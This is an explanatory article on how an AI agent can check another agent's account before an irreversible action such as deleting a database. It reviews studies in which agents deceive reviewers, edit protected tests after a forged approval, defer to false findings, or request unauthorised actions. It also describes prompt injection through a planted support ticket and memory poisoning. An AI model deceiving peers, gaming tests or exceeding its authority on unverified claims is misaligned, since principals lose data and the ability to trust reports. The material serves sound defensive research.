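# Checking an AI agent's account of a task by asking other agents

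## What happens when one AI agent asks another to act

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out a sequence of actions. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists its main parts as the model, a memory that keeps information between steps, tools that act on other systems, a pattern that structures the model's reasoning, and guardrails that restrict what the agent may do. A tool can be a web search, a database query or a command that deletes a file. Ordinary code runs the model in a loop, giving it the task and the results so far, executing the tool call it writes, and returning the outcome for the next step.

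In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a larger task and send each other messages. Each usually has its own role, tools and permissions, so one agent often needs another to do something it cannot do itself. It then sends a request with reasons, for example that a person has approved the action, that an earlier step is complete, or that a safeguard is in place. The receiving agent has to decide whether to act on reasons it may be unable to check directly.

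### A request to delete a database

Suppose a company is retiring an old customer system and five agents work on the project. An operations agent looks after servers and storage. A deployment agent has permission to create, change and remove live systems. A test agent runs automated tests, a monitoring agent watches the traffic and health of running services, and a documentation agent maintains the project's written records. The operations agent asks the deployment agent to delete the old customer database. It adds that the owner approved the deletion today, that a backup finished last night, and that no service still reads the database.

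Deletion is hard to undo. If the backup does not exist, the customer records are lost. If a forgotten invoicing service still reads the database, that service fails as soon as the deployment agent deletes it. But if the agent refuses, the company keeps paying for storage and holding personal data it no longer needs, and the rest of the project waits for a step that may have been safe.

The operations agent is the requesting agent, which asks for an action. The deployment agent is the receiving agent, which must decide whether to act. The test, monitoring and documentation agents are its peers. They work on the same task and can answer questions about the account, but they have no authority over the deployment agent. The account is the requesting agent's description of what is true, what has happened, what the owner approved and why the action is needed. Here it consists of three claims and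 the suggestion that together they make deletion safe.

Each claim has a source of record, the system or person that can settle whether the claim is true. The backup service is the source for the backup, the database's access log is the source for the remaining readers, and the owner is the source for the approval. In this example the owner is also the principal, the person or organisation that the agents work for and that can authorise actions.

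AI companies draw a similar line between those who can instruct a model and those who only give it information. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. This usage is somewhat broader than the one above, because an instance of Claude that directs subagents counts as their principal. What the subagents send back counts as information, not instructions, and Claude need not obey an agent that is not its principal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Chain of Command, a related framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation.

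In the example, neither agent directs the other, so the operations agent cannot authorise the deletion and can only report that the owner did. Anthropic advises caution in a comparable case. If text in a user's message is presented as coming from the business that deployed Claude, and nothing verifies this, Claude would be right to be wary of trusting that text more than the user. Claude can be less wary when following the text would make it more careful. By the same reasoning, a message that the owner wants the deletion postponed would need much less checking than one that the owner wants it done today.

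Even a real approval may cover less than the request. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, a person who delegates authority normally passes on only part of it. The draft calls this attenuation. The owner might have approved deleting only a test copy, or deleting the live database only after the quarter's accounts are closed. An operations agent could describe either approval as "the owner approved this".

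### What the deployment agent can see

The deployment agent sees only part of the project, a condition that researchers call partial observability. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for collaboration between agents, describes this condition formally. Each agent has an observation function, a memory, a rule for updating the memory, and separate functions for choosing actions and messages. In each round, the agent receives its local view of the environment and the messages other agents sent it in the previous round. It updates its memory, then acts and sends messages.

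Two agents on one project can therefore have different information about it, and a message describes the project as its sender last saw it. For example, a service may have reconnected to the database after the operations agent last checked the traffic but before the deployment agent read the message.

Some of the limits are deliberate. In one task that Chu and colleagues designed, five agents each have a private calendar and must agree on a meeting time without disclosing their full schedules. Companies restrict access for similar reasons, and the deployment agent may well be allowed to delete a database but not to read the backup service's job history. Other limits come from how the system runs. When Anthropic directed several swarms of agents to build a fantasy game, it gave each agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the others. The company notes that coordination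 gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work. In a search for software vulnerabilities, an agent that misses a bug does not directly undermine the rest of the swarm. The deployment agent is in a harder position because it acts on what the operations agent tells it, including any mistakes.

An agent's view is also limited in time. *MACRO-LLM* (2026), which presents a framework for agents that reason together, distinguishes a spatial limit (each agent perceives only a fraction of the whole) from a temporal one. The temporal limit comes from the context window, the fixed amount of text that a model can take in at once. Wibowo and Polyzos explain that when a conversation outgrows the window, some of it is dropped, and the agent can lose safety instructions or important facts from the start of its work. For example, the deployment agent may have received a note three weeks ago that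 the invoicing service would be the last to move, and it may no longer have that note.

It is impractical for every agent to share all its information with every other agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when one agent makes a decision, the others do not automatically have the inputs to its task. If all the agents have context windows of the same size, an agent overseeing several others cannot observe all of their information at once.

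So the deployment agent acts on a belief. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, writes this as

$$b_i(s) = P(s \mid \theta_i)$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world, $\theta_i$ is the signal that agent $i$ has received, and $b_i(s)$ is the probability that the agent gives to that state in light of the signal. Let $s$ be "a usable backup exists". The signal then includes the operations agent's message, and it is easy to misread what that message adds. The deployment agent has observed that the operations agent *wrote* that a backup finished. It has not observed a backup. How far the message should raise its belief depends on how often an agent in that position would write the same sentence if there were no backup.

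*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes messages that carry evidence for their claims, and it begins with a similar case. One agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. It says that a named person approved refunds of up to $200 for that order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a particular server. The receiver has only the sender's word for all of this. Ghosh points out that a digital signature doesn't change that, because it proves who sent the message, and the sender is the one whose claims are in doubt.

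### Three ways the account can be false

The operations agent may have made an honest mistake. Last night's backup may have been of a different database with a similar name, or the job may have ended with an error and the agent read "ended" as "succeeded". Language models also hallucinate, producing plausible but wrong outputs, and Ghosh notes that these include reports of tool results that never occurred. So an agent can say that it checked the backup when its tool call failed. Here nobody has deliberately misled the agent, and the error serves no goal. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that the damage can still spread once other agents act on the error.

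An outsider may instead have manipulated the operations agent. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it, leading the model to disregard its original instructions. Someone who wants the customer records destroyed could file a support ticket with a paragraph that looks like the owner's approval. The operations agent reads the ticket and passes the approval on in its own words. The deployment agent then sees a claim from a fellow agent, not the ticket behind it. Ghosh describes this as laundering fabricated facts and authority through the system. Wibowo and Polyzos add slower methods, in which an attacker plants a false record in an agent's long-term memory, or in a database from which it retrieves documents, and the record may cause harm much later. Another process can also impersonate the operations agent by sending the message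 in its name. A signature does help here, unless the impostor has obtained the agent's credentials.

The remaining possibility is that the operations agent is deliberately deceiving the deployment agent. It has information that contradicts its account but gives the account anyway because doing so serves some goal. The goal can be ordinary. Suppose the agent has been told to cut storage costs by the end of the day, but last night's backup failed and a new one would take six hours. Writing "the backup finished" gets the database deleted on time. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* identifies the two conditions behind such deception as information that only one side has and conflicting goals. It also notes that its authors know of no technique by which existing language models can inspect and interpret other models' internal calculations. The deployment agent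 therefore cannot check for deception by examining the operations agent's internal calculations.

All three can produce the same message, but the distinction matters because they affect the other agents differently. A mislabelled dashboard misleads every agent that consults it. A planted ticket misleads the agents that have read it, which may include the documentation agent. An agent that deceives on purpose can also influence its peers in advance, for instance by announcing the backup to the whole project an hour before it sends the request. The account may also be partly true. The owner's approval and the completed backup may both be real, but the deletion is still a mistake if even one reader remains.

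### Corroboration and independent verification

*Claude's Constitution* says Claude should be slow to intervene on its own if it comes across apparent fraud during a task, because it often has limited context, it cannot always verify claims or consult trusted colleagues before acting, and someone may be deceiving it to trigger a harmful intervention. The deployment agent has most of these limitations, but it can consult colleagues. It asks the monitoring agent whether there is a backup of the old customer database, and the monitoring agent replies, "Yes, there is a backup."

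The monitoring agent could have produced that reply in two ways. It may have repeated the operations agent's statement about the backup, which it had seen in a message copied to the whole project. Or it may have queried the backup service and found a completed job for this database from last night.

Both replies are corroboration, which means that another agent agrees with the account, whatever its basis for agreeing. Only the second rests on independent verification, which means checking the claim against evidence that neither the requesting agent nor its message could have influenced. If the backup is missing, the monitoring agent that repeated the message would still answer yes, so its answer gives the deployment agent no new information. The monitoring agent that queried the service would have found no completed job.

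A peer's check may not be independent even when the peer looks something up. If the operations agent's message links to a status page that the operations agent writes, a peer that follows the link is reading the same account again. A backup record that the operations agent has permission to edit has the same problem. Independence depends on who could have influenced the evidence, so querying a system with an official-sounding name does not guarantee it.

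When the monitoring agent reports that it queried the backup service, the deployment agent did not see the query happen. The monitoring agent could report a tool result that never occurred, just as the operations agent could. Each claim therefore needs a verification status, a note that records whether anyone checked it, who did, and how. "The monitoring agent queried the backup service at 15:10 and attached the job record" is a better note than "Confirmed by the monitoring agent" because the deployment agent can assess the evidence and, if it has access, repeat the query.

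### The steps in order

Agents have less need of a checking procedure if they already notice false accounts well without one.

1. The deployment agent splits the request into separate claims and finds the source of record for each. "The owner approved this" and "a backup finished" need different evidence.
2. It chooses which peers to ask, with attention to what each can see and to whether they share a model, a context or a source that could give them all the same error.
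3. It questions them without supplying the answer it expects, and records the verification status of every claim.
4. It weighs the answers against the harm that a wrong deletion would do. Then it acts, declines, or takes the question to the owner.
5. It considers whether the peers have reasons of their own to confirm a false account, including collusion, in which agents act together against what their principals want.
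6. Where a record or a signature can settle a claim, it checks that directly and does not rely on a peer's answer.
7. Before anyone trusts the procedure with a live database, its designers test it on true accounts as well as false ones. A deployment agent that refuses every request would never act on a false account, and it would never finish the project either.

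## How well AI agents detect a false account

Without a checking procedure, AI agents notice some false accounts and miss many. In the experiments published so far, the strongest model did well when several agents reported on the same facts and one of them lied. Reviewing agents did much worse against a single persistent proposer that had been told to deceive them. A few agents also took a prohibited action because a message claimed that a person had approved it. Much of the difference comes from what the receiving agent could inspect for itself.

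### Comparing reports to find a liar

An agent that cannot see the facts can still compare what others tell it about them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this ability by the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for risky behaviour in AI models. In each episode, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts send it overlapping reports, each covering part of this world, such as the speed of one route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter for the decision, and nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable.

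The overlap makes the liar detectable because a false report eventually contradicts an honest one. To measure how well a model uses these contradictions, the team compared it with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including contradictory ones. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted the liar.

Suppose a route takes 30 minutes. Two honest scouts report 30 and the liar reports 60. An agent following "Trust everyone" averages the reports to 40 minutes and picks another route that takes 35. An agent following "Learn who lies" ignores the liar's report once it has identified the liar, and picks the right route. A model that scores close to "Trust everyone" has made little use of the contradictions between reports, while one that scores close to "Learn who lies" has used them about as well as possible.

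As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally recovered more of the gap between the two policies, and this ordering held in four scenarios. Anthropic does not give the number of episodes, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

The listener also has several advantages that the deployment agent lacks. It makes ten or more decisions and can learn from the early ones which scout is unreliable, while the deployment agent may receive only one request to delete the database. The three honest scouts make no mistakes, whereas peers built on the same model often behave alike and may repeat the same error. The experimenters also made sure that the scouts' observations overlapped. If only the operations agent has looked at the backup, no other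 agent has an observation that could contradict its report.

### When the lone report is the true one

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents had to believe a lone source. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden-profile task. Groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties to buy. The facts that all the agents share favour the worse option, but individual agents also hold facts that the others lack, and these should lead the group to choose the better one. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

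The team ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of episodes, and groups built on the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or about 31%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the low success rates were not due to the models being unable to work out the answer.

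A group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact never mentions it, or drops it once the others seem to agree. It can also fail because the others keep the majority view after hearing the fact. Research on human groups has found the same pattern, with discussion settling on what everyone already knows.

Making agents generally more suspicious helps with the scouts but hurts in the hidden-profile task. Two versions of the deletion request show why.

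In the first version, the operations agent reports that no service reads the customer database. The monitoring and test agents have both looked at today's traffic and saw the invoicing service connect. The deployment agent should discount the operations agent's report, which no other agent supports. In the second version, only the monitoring agent has looked at today's traffic, and it correctly reports that the invoicing service connected this morning. The operations, test and documentation agents all contradict it, answering that nothing reads the database, because they have all read last week's migration plan.

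If the deployment agent doubts every report that no other agent supports, it handles the first version correctly but deletes a live database in the second. If it readily believes lone reports, it makes the opposite mistake. Anthropic concludes from the two experiments that adjusting one overall level of trust to fix one failure makes the other worse.

A model can do well on both tasks by considering what each agent observed. In the first version, other agents looked at the same traffic and saw something different from what the operations agent claimed. In the second, the three agents that disagreed with the monitoring agent had not looked at all, so their agreement did not count against what it saw. Mythos 5 did well on both. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but the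 models did not tend to act on that knowledge without a prompt.

### False facts in requests and discussions

The scout experiment gives the listener several sources, but a request like the operations agent's usually comes from one agent that wants a particular answer. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this situation at a much larger scale in *Inter-Agent Influence*. In three of their five environments, one agent submits a proposal, which always contains grounds for rejection, and a second agent approves or rejects it. The proposal is a new product feature that must comply with European data protection law, a piece of software with a security flaw, or a scientific report that must follow a plan the researchers registered in advance.

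Depending on the run, the experimenters told the proposer to deceive the reviewer, persuade it without lying, or coerce it. Baseline runs contained no such instruction. The team ran each combination of proposer model, reviewer model, scenario and instruction 100 times. Together with a scheduling task, these runs produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

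When proposers were told to deceive, reviewers approved 43% of the proposals with a false claim and 27% of those without one. The gap was much larger in the data protection reviews (48% against 16%) than in the code reviews (48% against 44%).

The comparison behind the 16-point overall gap is observational, as Smith and colleagues note, so the gap is not necessarily the effect of lying. The experimenters did not choose at random which transcripts would contain a false claim. Models that lie more readily may also argue better, and a proposer that meets resistance writes more messages, which gives it more opportunities to lie.

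They did, however, assign the instruction to deceive, so comparing those runs with the baseline gives an estimate of its effect. The instruction raised approval by 31.2 percentage points across the three environments. A baseline run ended with the reviewer's first decision, but a proposer told to deceive could try again after a rejection, with up to four messages in total. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra chances rather than the deception.

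The persuasion runs help to separate the two, because those proposers could also try again. The instruction to persuade raised approval by 18.9 points, so under the same rules for repeated attempts, the instruction to deceive added about 12 points more. This difference is still not a clean measure of the effect of lying, because 57% of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim even though the prompt forbade fabrication, compared with 77% of the deception transcripts.

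Reviewers were better at recognising threats. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time, and the instruction to coerce raised approval by only 5.7 points. An agent that resists open pressure may still believe a false statement made calmly.

Deception also worked between equals, which is closer to the relation between the operations agent and the deployment agent. In the scheduling task, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The first agent got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs when instructed to negotiate fairly and in 69.7% when instructed to deceive.

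#### Claims that no document settles

The reviewers in the first three environments had evidence available. In the data protection reviews, the policy and the description of the proposed feature were already in the reviewer's context. In the code reviews, the reviewer could run a security test that exposed the flaw. But many approvals relied on statements that these materials did not cover. For instance, some code authors claimed that a load balancer (a system that distributes incoming requests among servers) admitted only certain traffic. They had no way of knowing this, and the reviewers repeated it as fact.

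Smith and colleagues did not count such statements as false claims, because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. These statements appear in most of the code-review approvals that had no recorded false claim. Many of the supposedly honest runs therefore also relied on an unsupported account, which helps to explain why the gap in code review was only four points.

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents adopt a false statement when they can only talk to each other. It has 226 tasks in which the experimenters place a false statement in one agent's context at the start. The task format gives each agent a role, a prompt and a list of the agents it hears from, but no tool for looking up the fact. A separate language model judges each response from the agents exposed to the statement. A response counts as adopting the falsehood if any substantive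 part of it depends on the statement being true.

This definition includes relying on the false claim without explicitly affirming it. In one task, the false claim was that two services communicated on a particular network port. An agent asked whether traffic on that port ran in one direction or both, so that it could write the firewall rules. Although the agent asked a clarifying question, its plan still assumed the wrong port, so the response counted as adoption. An agent that asks for verification before doing anything that depends on the claim does not count as adopting it.

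| Model | Average share of responses that adopted the false statement |
|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.3% |

Llama was clearly worse than the other three models, and the differences among those three are too small to be statistically reliable. For each of the three, at least half the tasks had no response that adopted the falsehood, so the average comes from the remaining tasks. In a separate test with Llama, more plausible statements spread further. Across the four models, adoption was higher in DevOps tasks (deploying and running software) than in software or data engineering tasks, at 31% against about 22%. Deleting a customer database would count as a DevOps task.

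These are small or older models, and newer ones may do better. The scores also depend on a judgement that people find difficult, as two human annotators agreed on 84% of the 45 responses they labelled. Still, the results show that an agent can treat a statement as established when it had no chance to check it, even though it could have asked for a check or marked the statement as uncertain.

### False approvals

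Most of the false claims so far have been about facts. Claims about permission pose a further difficulty, because a person can approve something in a conversation that leaves no record the receiving agent can open. The agent may have only a message reporting the approval.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested two kinds of social influence, a false approval and the example of a peer. In each of the study's seven software-repair tasks, the code has a real bug, and the test file contains a requirement that no correct repair can satisfy. The only way to make every test pass is to edit the test file, which the instructions prohibit. The agent can fix the bug, report the contradiction and stop, or it can edit the test file anyway.

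The agent receives one of four messages. The default message only describes the contradiction and the prohibited way around it. Two others add that a peer, "Agent-22", edited the tests and completed the task. One says the peer was not penalized, and the other says someone blocked and reversed its edit. The last message contains a forged claim that a human principal has cleared the agent to modify the tests for this task, but the prohibition still applies.

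Zhang ran the tasks with three models and three combinations of instructions and tools. The table shows the total number of episodes across those combinations and how many included an edit to the protected tests.

| Model | Default message | Peer's example | Forged authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 16 | 0 of 33 | 2 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 14 |

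No model followed the peer's example. This is less surprising in two of the three combinations, because their instructions stated that a peer's behaviour never counts as authorisation. The third combination's instructions lacked that clause, but none of its 30 peer episodes included an edit either.

All three edits came after the forged authorisation. Sol made two of them in seven episodes with a full set of command-line and editing tools. In seven episodes with a more limited set, it considered the edit once but never made it. Gemini made the third edit in one of five episodes under the wording without the explicit clause about peers, and it restored the tests on its next turn.

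These samples are very small. An agent that made the prohibited edit in a third of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of making no such edit in seven episodes. So zero in seven does not establish that a model is safe, and two in seven is weak evidence of how often Sol would do this elsewhere. The two kinds of message also make different claims. The peer's example describes what another agent did, which leaves the rule unchanged even if the description is true, whereas the forged authorisation claims that the rule no longer applies.

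One of Sol's episodes shows why an approval is harder to check than a technical claim. The agent found the original developers' fix for the bug online and verified it, but then accepted the claimed authorisation and edited the tests. It had no record of the approval to consult, so it could only have asked for clarification or referred the matter to a human.

But an agent can refuse to act on an approval without proving it false. Fable left the tests unedited in all 20 episodes with the forged authorisation. Under the wording without the clause about peers, it cited an instruction to stop when tests are flawed, or treated the claimed approval as an attempt to manipulate it. Under the stricter instructions, it reasoned that a message from that source could not override the standing restriction, and it referred the matter to a human every time. The deployment agent could likewise leave the database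 in place and ask the owner.

#### Why claimed authority made no difference in one study

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) seems to point the other way, since a claim of authority had no visible effect there. The agents, which all use the small model Qwen3-4B, prepare a short briefing about an event or a resource with help from other services on a simulated web. In one test, a peer asks the agent to mark a figure as verified although the record that would support it is missing. In half the cases, the peer adds that it certifies the figure as the verification coordinator. The agent wrongly marked the figure as verified in none of the 60 cases with this claim and none of the 60 without it.

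In a second test, the peer asked for an action that the user had not approved, again with or without a claim of authority. The agent requested the unauthorised action in 60 of 60 cases under each condition.

Neither result shows that the agents resist authority. In the first test, there were no errors among these 60 cases for the authority claim to increase. In the second, the agent failed every time without the claim, so the error rate could not rise. The study therefore does not contradict the finding that a forged authorisation can work.

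Another form of pressure did have a measurable effect. The agent first agreed to prepare a briefing and have the evidence reviewed. A peer then proposed releasing the briefing outside the organisation. The agent requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 cases when the peer didn't mention the earlier agreement, and in 58 when the peer cited it as support for the release. The agreement, the proposal and the user's permissions were the same in both versions.

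### What the receiving agent could inspect

Zhang also placed three agents in a shared code repository with a message board they could use freely. There were 42 such teams, in six groups of seven. Some consisted of three Sol agents, and others combined Sol, Fable and Gemini. When one agent posted that a line of code was wrong, the others usually opened the relevant code or test before endorsing the claim or changing course. The mixed teams identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 episodes, compared with 14 of 21 for the all-Sol teams.

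The agents on the message board seem much more cautious than the reviewers who repeated unsupported claims about a load balancer, but they also had an easy way to check. Readers of a post about a line of code knew where to look, and every agent in the team could open the file. The code reviewers had no comparable access to the company's network, and the agents in the belief-spreading tasks from *AgentCollabBench* had only the conversation. In the test-editing study, the forged authorisation came without a record that the agent could open, so the agent could only ask for clarification or refer the matter to a human.

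Agents in the message-board teams often inspected a claim when it was easy to do so, but Zhang did not plant any false or malicious posts, so the study does not measure how often they would have caught a lie. Zhang also describes checking as the dominant pattern without giving a rate for it.

The deletion request contains both kinds of claim. If the deployment agent can query the access log, it can handle "no service reads the database" much as those agents handled a claim about code. "The owner approved it today" is closer to the forged authorisation, unless the owner left a record or can answer a question.

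Access to the evidence is not always enough, though. In the study by Boots, the agent could see a record stating that the user had not approved the release, but in most cases it still requested the release after the peer appealed to the earlier agreement. The briefing remained accurate, but the agent failed to follow the permission record.

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) gave four Claude models 20 radiology images, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent first answered from the image, then received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The researchers looked only at cases in which the first answer was correct.

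Claude Opus 5 had answered 13 of these cases correctly, but it abandoned 10 of those answers after the radiologist's supposed finding and 1 after the tool's. The other three models abandoned between 86% and 89% of their correct answers after the radiologist's sentence. The image was available throughout. In one case, Opus 5 first described the normal curve of the patient's diaphragm. After the false finding, it agreed with the radiologist that the curve had disappeared. An agent's statement that it has looked at the evidence is therefore weak proof that it checked independently.

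The comparison between radiologist and tool is less clear. The agent always saw the radiologist's sentence but saw the tool's finding only if it called the tool. The radiologist's finding was also in prose and the tool's in structured data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the named source from that of the format. Opus 5 may also have been ignoring the tool more than detecting its errors, since in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 20 images.

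An X-ray requires interpretation, and the four models answered only 72% to 90% of the questions correctly without help. An agent that doubts its own reading has a reason to defer to an expert. It usually has less reason to doubt its reading of a software test result or a backup record.

The information an agent receives with the evidence also affects how it acts. Boots tested three ways of presenting information in 80 further sets of cases that included misleading messages from a peer. With the ordinary presentation, agents requested an unauthorised action in 47.5% of cases. The rate was 76.25% when they also saw where each report came from. It was 15% when they received instructions for checking evidence and permissions, together with the results of trusted checks on whether the records supported the claims. In matching cases without an attack, the agents completed all 80 tasks, including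 40 that required an approved action. Because the third presentation combined instructions with check results, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In the remaining 15% of cases, only a separate program that compared each request with the user's actual permissions stopped the action.

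## Splitting a request into claims and finding what can settle each

In the study by Boots, an agent could keep its briefing accurate and still release it without permission. The truth of a statement is separate from the user's consent to an action, but the operations agent's message combines the two. A peer that reads "the owner approved the deletion, the backup finished and nothing reads the database" can answer "yes, that's right" after checking only one of the three claims. So the deployment agent splits the message into separate claims before asking anyone about it.

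### Four kinds of claim

A claim about present state describes how things are now, such as "no service reads the database". The monitoring agent, or any other agent with access to the traffic data, could have observed this. The observation soon goes out of date, so the deployment agent needs one made just before it acts.

"A backup finished last night" is a claim about a past event. If it is true, it stays true, but the backup may no longer be useful. Someone may have removed the file this morning, or customers may have changed their details since the job ran. The company needs to be able to restore the data today. The operations agent left out this claim about the present, so the deployment agent adds it to the list.

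"The owner approved this" also reports a past event, but approvals need their own category. Unlike a backup job, an approval permits a particular action, may have conditions or an expiry date, and counts only if it came from someone entitled to give it.

Claims about purpose explain why the project needs the action. The operations agent implied that the old database must be deleted today. The owner can confirm this, but logs can't. The project plan may show what the owner wanted when the plan was last updated. The purpose affects whether a milder action would be enough. If the company wants to save on storage, it could move the database to a cheap archive and restore it if necessary. If it wants to stop holding personal data, archiving the database or keeping the backup would defeat the purpose.

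### Wording a claim so that a record can settle it

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts the method auditors have long used to turn loose statements into checkable ones. Before anyone looks at the evidence, a claim must name four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

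In Zhao's example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The checkable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with version 3 of a policy. That policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments, but a reader can now see what it leaves out.

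The same treatment turns "no service still reads the database" into "apart from the backup job, no service has connected to the live customer database in the past 100 days, according to the access log". Each detail rules out a way the original sentence could sound true when the deletion was a mistake. A period of 100 days is long enough to include a job that runs once a quarter, and "live" excludes the test copy.

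Zhao allows three verdicts. A single authenticated exception contradicts a claim that every action complied. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, if the access log goes back only a week and shows no readers, the deployment agent should record "no reader in the past 100 days" as undecidable, not as supported.

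Some claims therefore need much more evidence than others. One job record can establish that a backup finished. To establish that nothing reads the database, the deployment agent needs a log that captures every reader, because an empty log could mean either that there were no readers or that the log missed them. A peer's report that it saw the job finish is direct evidence of a backup, but the value of a report that it saw no readers depends on how much of the traffic it could see.

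| Claim | A peer's possible basis | Source of record | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service reads the database (present state) | The monitoring agent watched today's traffic; the documentation agent read the migration plan | The database's access log | A service may read a copy of the data, or connect less often than the log goes back |
| A backup finished last night (past event) | The monitoring agent saw the completion notice | The backup service's job history | The job may have covered another database |
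| The company could restore the data today (present state) | The test agent restored the backup to a spare server | The backup service, together with a trial restore | Customers may have changed records since the backup |
| The owner approved the deletion (approval) | An agent read the owner's message | The owner, or a record that only the owner can write | The approval may cover only a test copy, carry a condition, or no longer stand |
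| The project needs the deletion today (purpose) | The documentation agent knows the plan and its history | The owner | The owner may not know that a milder action would do |

Asking a peer is useful when the peer can see a source the deployment agent cannot, or knows something no record contains. If the deployment agent can read the access log itself, it gains little by asking the monitoring agent what the log contains, but it may still learn something by asking whether any service gets the data by another route.

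### Four ways to arrive at the same answer

When the monitoring agent confirms the backup, it may have repeated the operations agent's message, queried the backup service, judged the claim plausible, or remembered something it saw.

Repeating a message adds no evidence for it, though repetition can be hard to recognise. If the documentation agent copied "backup complete" from the operations agent's message into the project record, the monitoring agent can truthfully answer that it found the backup in the project record, but the only evidence for that entry is the operations agent's word.

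A peer judging whether a claim is plausible relies on what it knows in general. Backups run every night and nearly always succeed, so a peer that says last night's backup worked will usually be right, but it will also say so on the night the backup fails. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two agents play a game of sorting objects into bins, each with only some of the clues to where the objects belonged. When the researchers removed all communication, some agents built on small Llama models still completed more than 81% of the games, which the researchers attribute to memorised patterns of likely moves. These agents also made more placements that the game rejected. Those mistakes did no harm, but an agent that deletes a database by mistake can't count on the deletion being rejected.

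Plausibility is more useful for casting doubt on a claim than for supporting it. If a full backup of this database normally takes six hours and the operations agent says one finished in forty minutes, a peer that knows the usual duration can point out the problem without checking any records.

A remembered observation can be real evidence. For example, the monitoring agent may have seen the backup service's completion notice at 2 a.m., hours before the operations agent wrote its message, so the message cannot have influenced what it saw. But the notice may have been about a different database, and the model answering the question now has both the notice and the message in its context. It may combine "a job completed" from the notice with "the customer database" from the message. The observation's age also matters, much more for a claim about readers than for a claim about last night's job.

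A fresh query avoids the problems of memory, but the operations agent may still have influenced which record is checked. Suppose its message says that "backup job 4471 finished" and the monitoring agent looks up job 4471. The backup service correctly returns a completed job, but that job backed up the test database. The monitoring agent should instead start from the identifier of the database that was meant to be backed up and search for the jobs that covered it.

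A peer's answer independently verifies a claim only if it rests on evidence that the operations agent could not have shaped and that would have looked different had the claim been false. Judging whether the claim is plausible doesn't meet this standard unless the peer compares the claim with evidence of its own. A peer's memory of what it observed can verify a claim about the time of the observation, and a query can verify a claim about the present.

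Even then, the deployment agent has only the peer's report that the verification took place. To judge how reliable the report is, it needs to know which system the peer checked, which database the record concerned, when the peer checked, who can edit the record, and where the peer got the search terms. If the deployment agent can confirm that an attached job record came from the backup service, it no longer depends on the peer's word. If the peer can't explain how it knows, the verification status should be recorded as corroborated on an unknown basis.

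### Why a peer cannot supply an approval

A peer that has examined the backup can tell the deployment agent whether it exists, because that doesn't depend on who reports it. But an approval has effect only because of who gave it. If the owner never approved the deletion, the monitoring, test and documentation agents can't replace that approval by agreeing that the deletion is a good idea.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this as a principle: delegation may copy or narrow the authority that the user granted, but it may not create authority, widen it or bring it into force early. According to the paper, an action is not authorised just because the task is ready, the agent's role suggests the action, the agents agree or the preparatory work is complete. In the database example, the backup may be done, deleting systems may be the deployment agent's job, and three peers may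 see no problem, but the deployment agent still has no permission.

Organisations have similar rules for people. Under UC San Diego's *Signature Authorization* guidance, employees with delegated authority to approve spending cannot approve payments to themselves or pass that authority to other employees. A colleague can still tell the accounts office that the right person signed, and the office can check for the signature.

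A relayed approval is useful to the deployment agent in the same way. Anthropic distinguishes information from instructions, and by that distinction "the owner approved this" is information that an approval may exist. The deployment agent can ask when, where and in what words the owner gave the approval, and then look for it or ask the owner.

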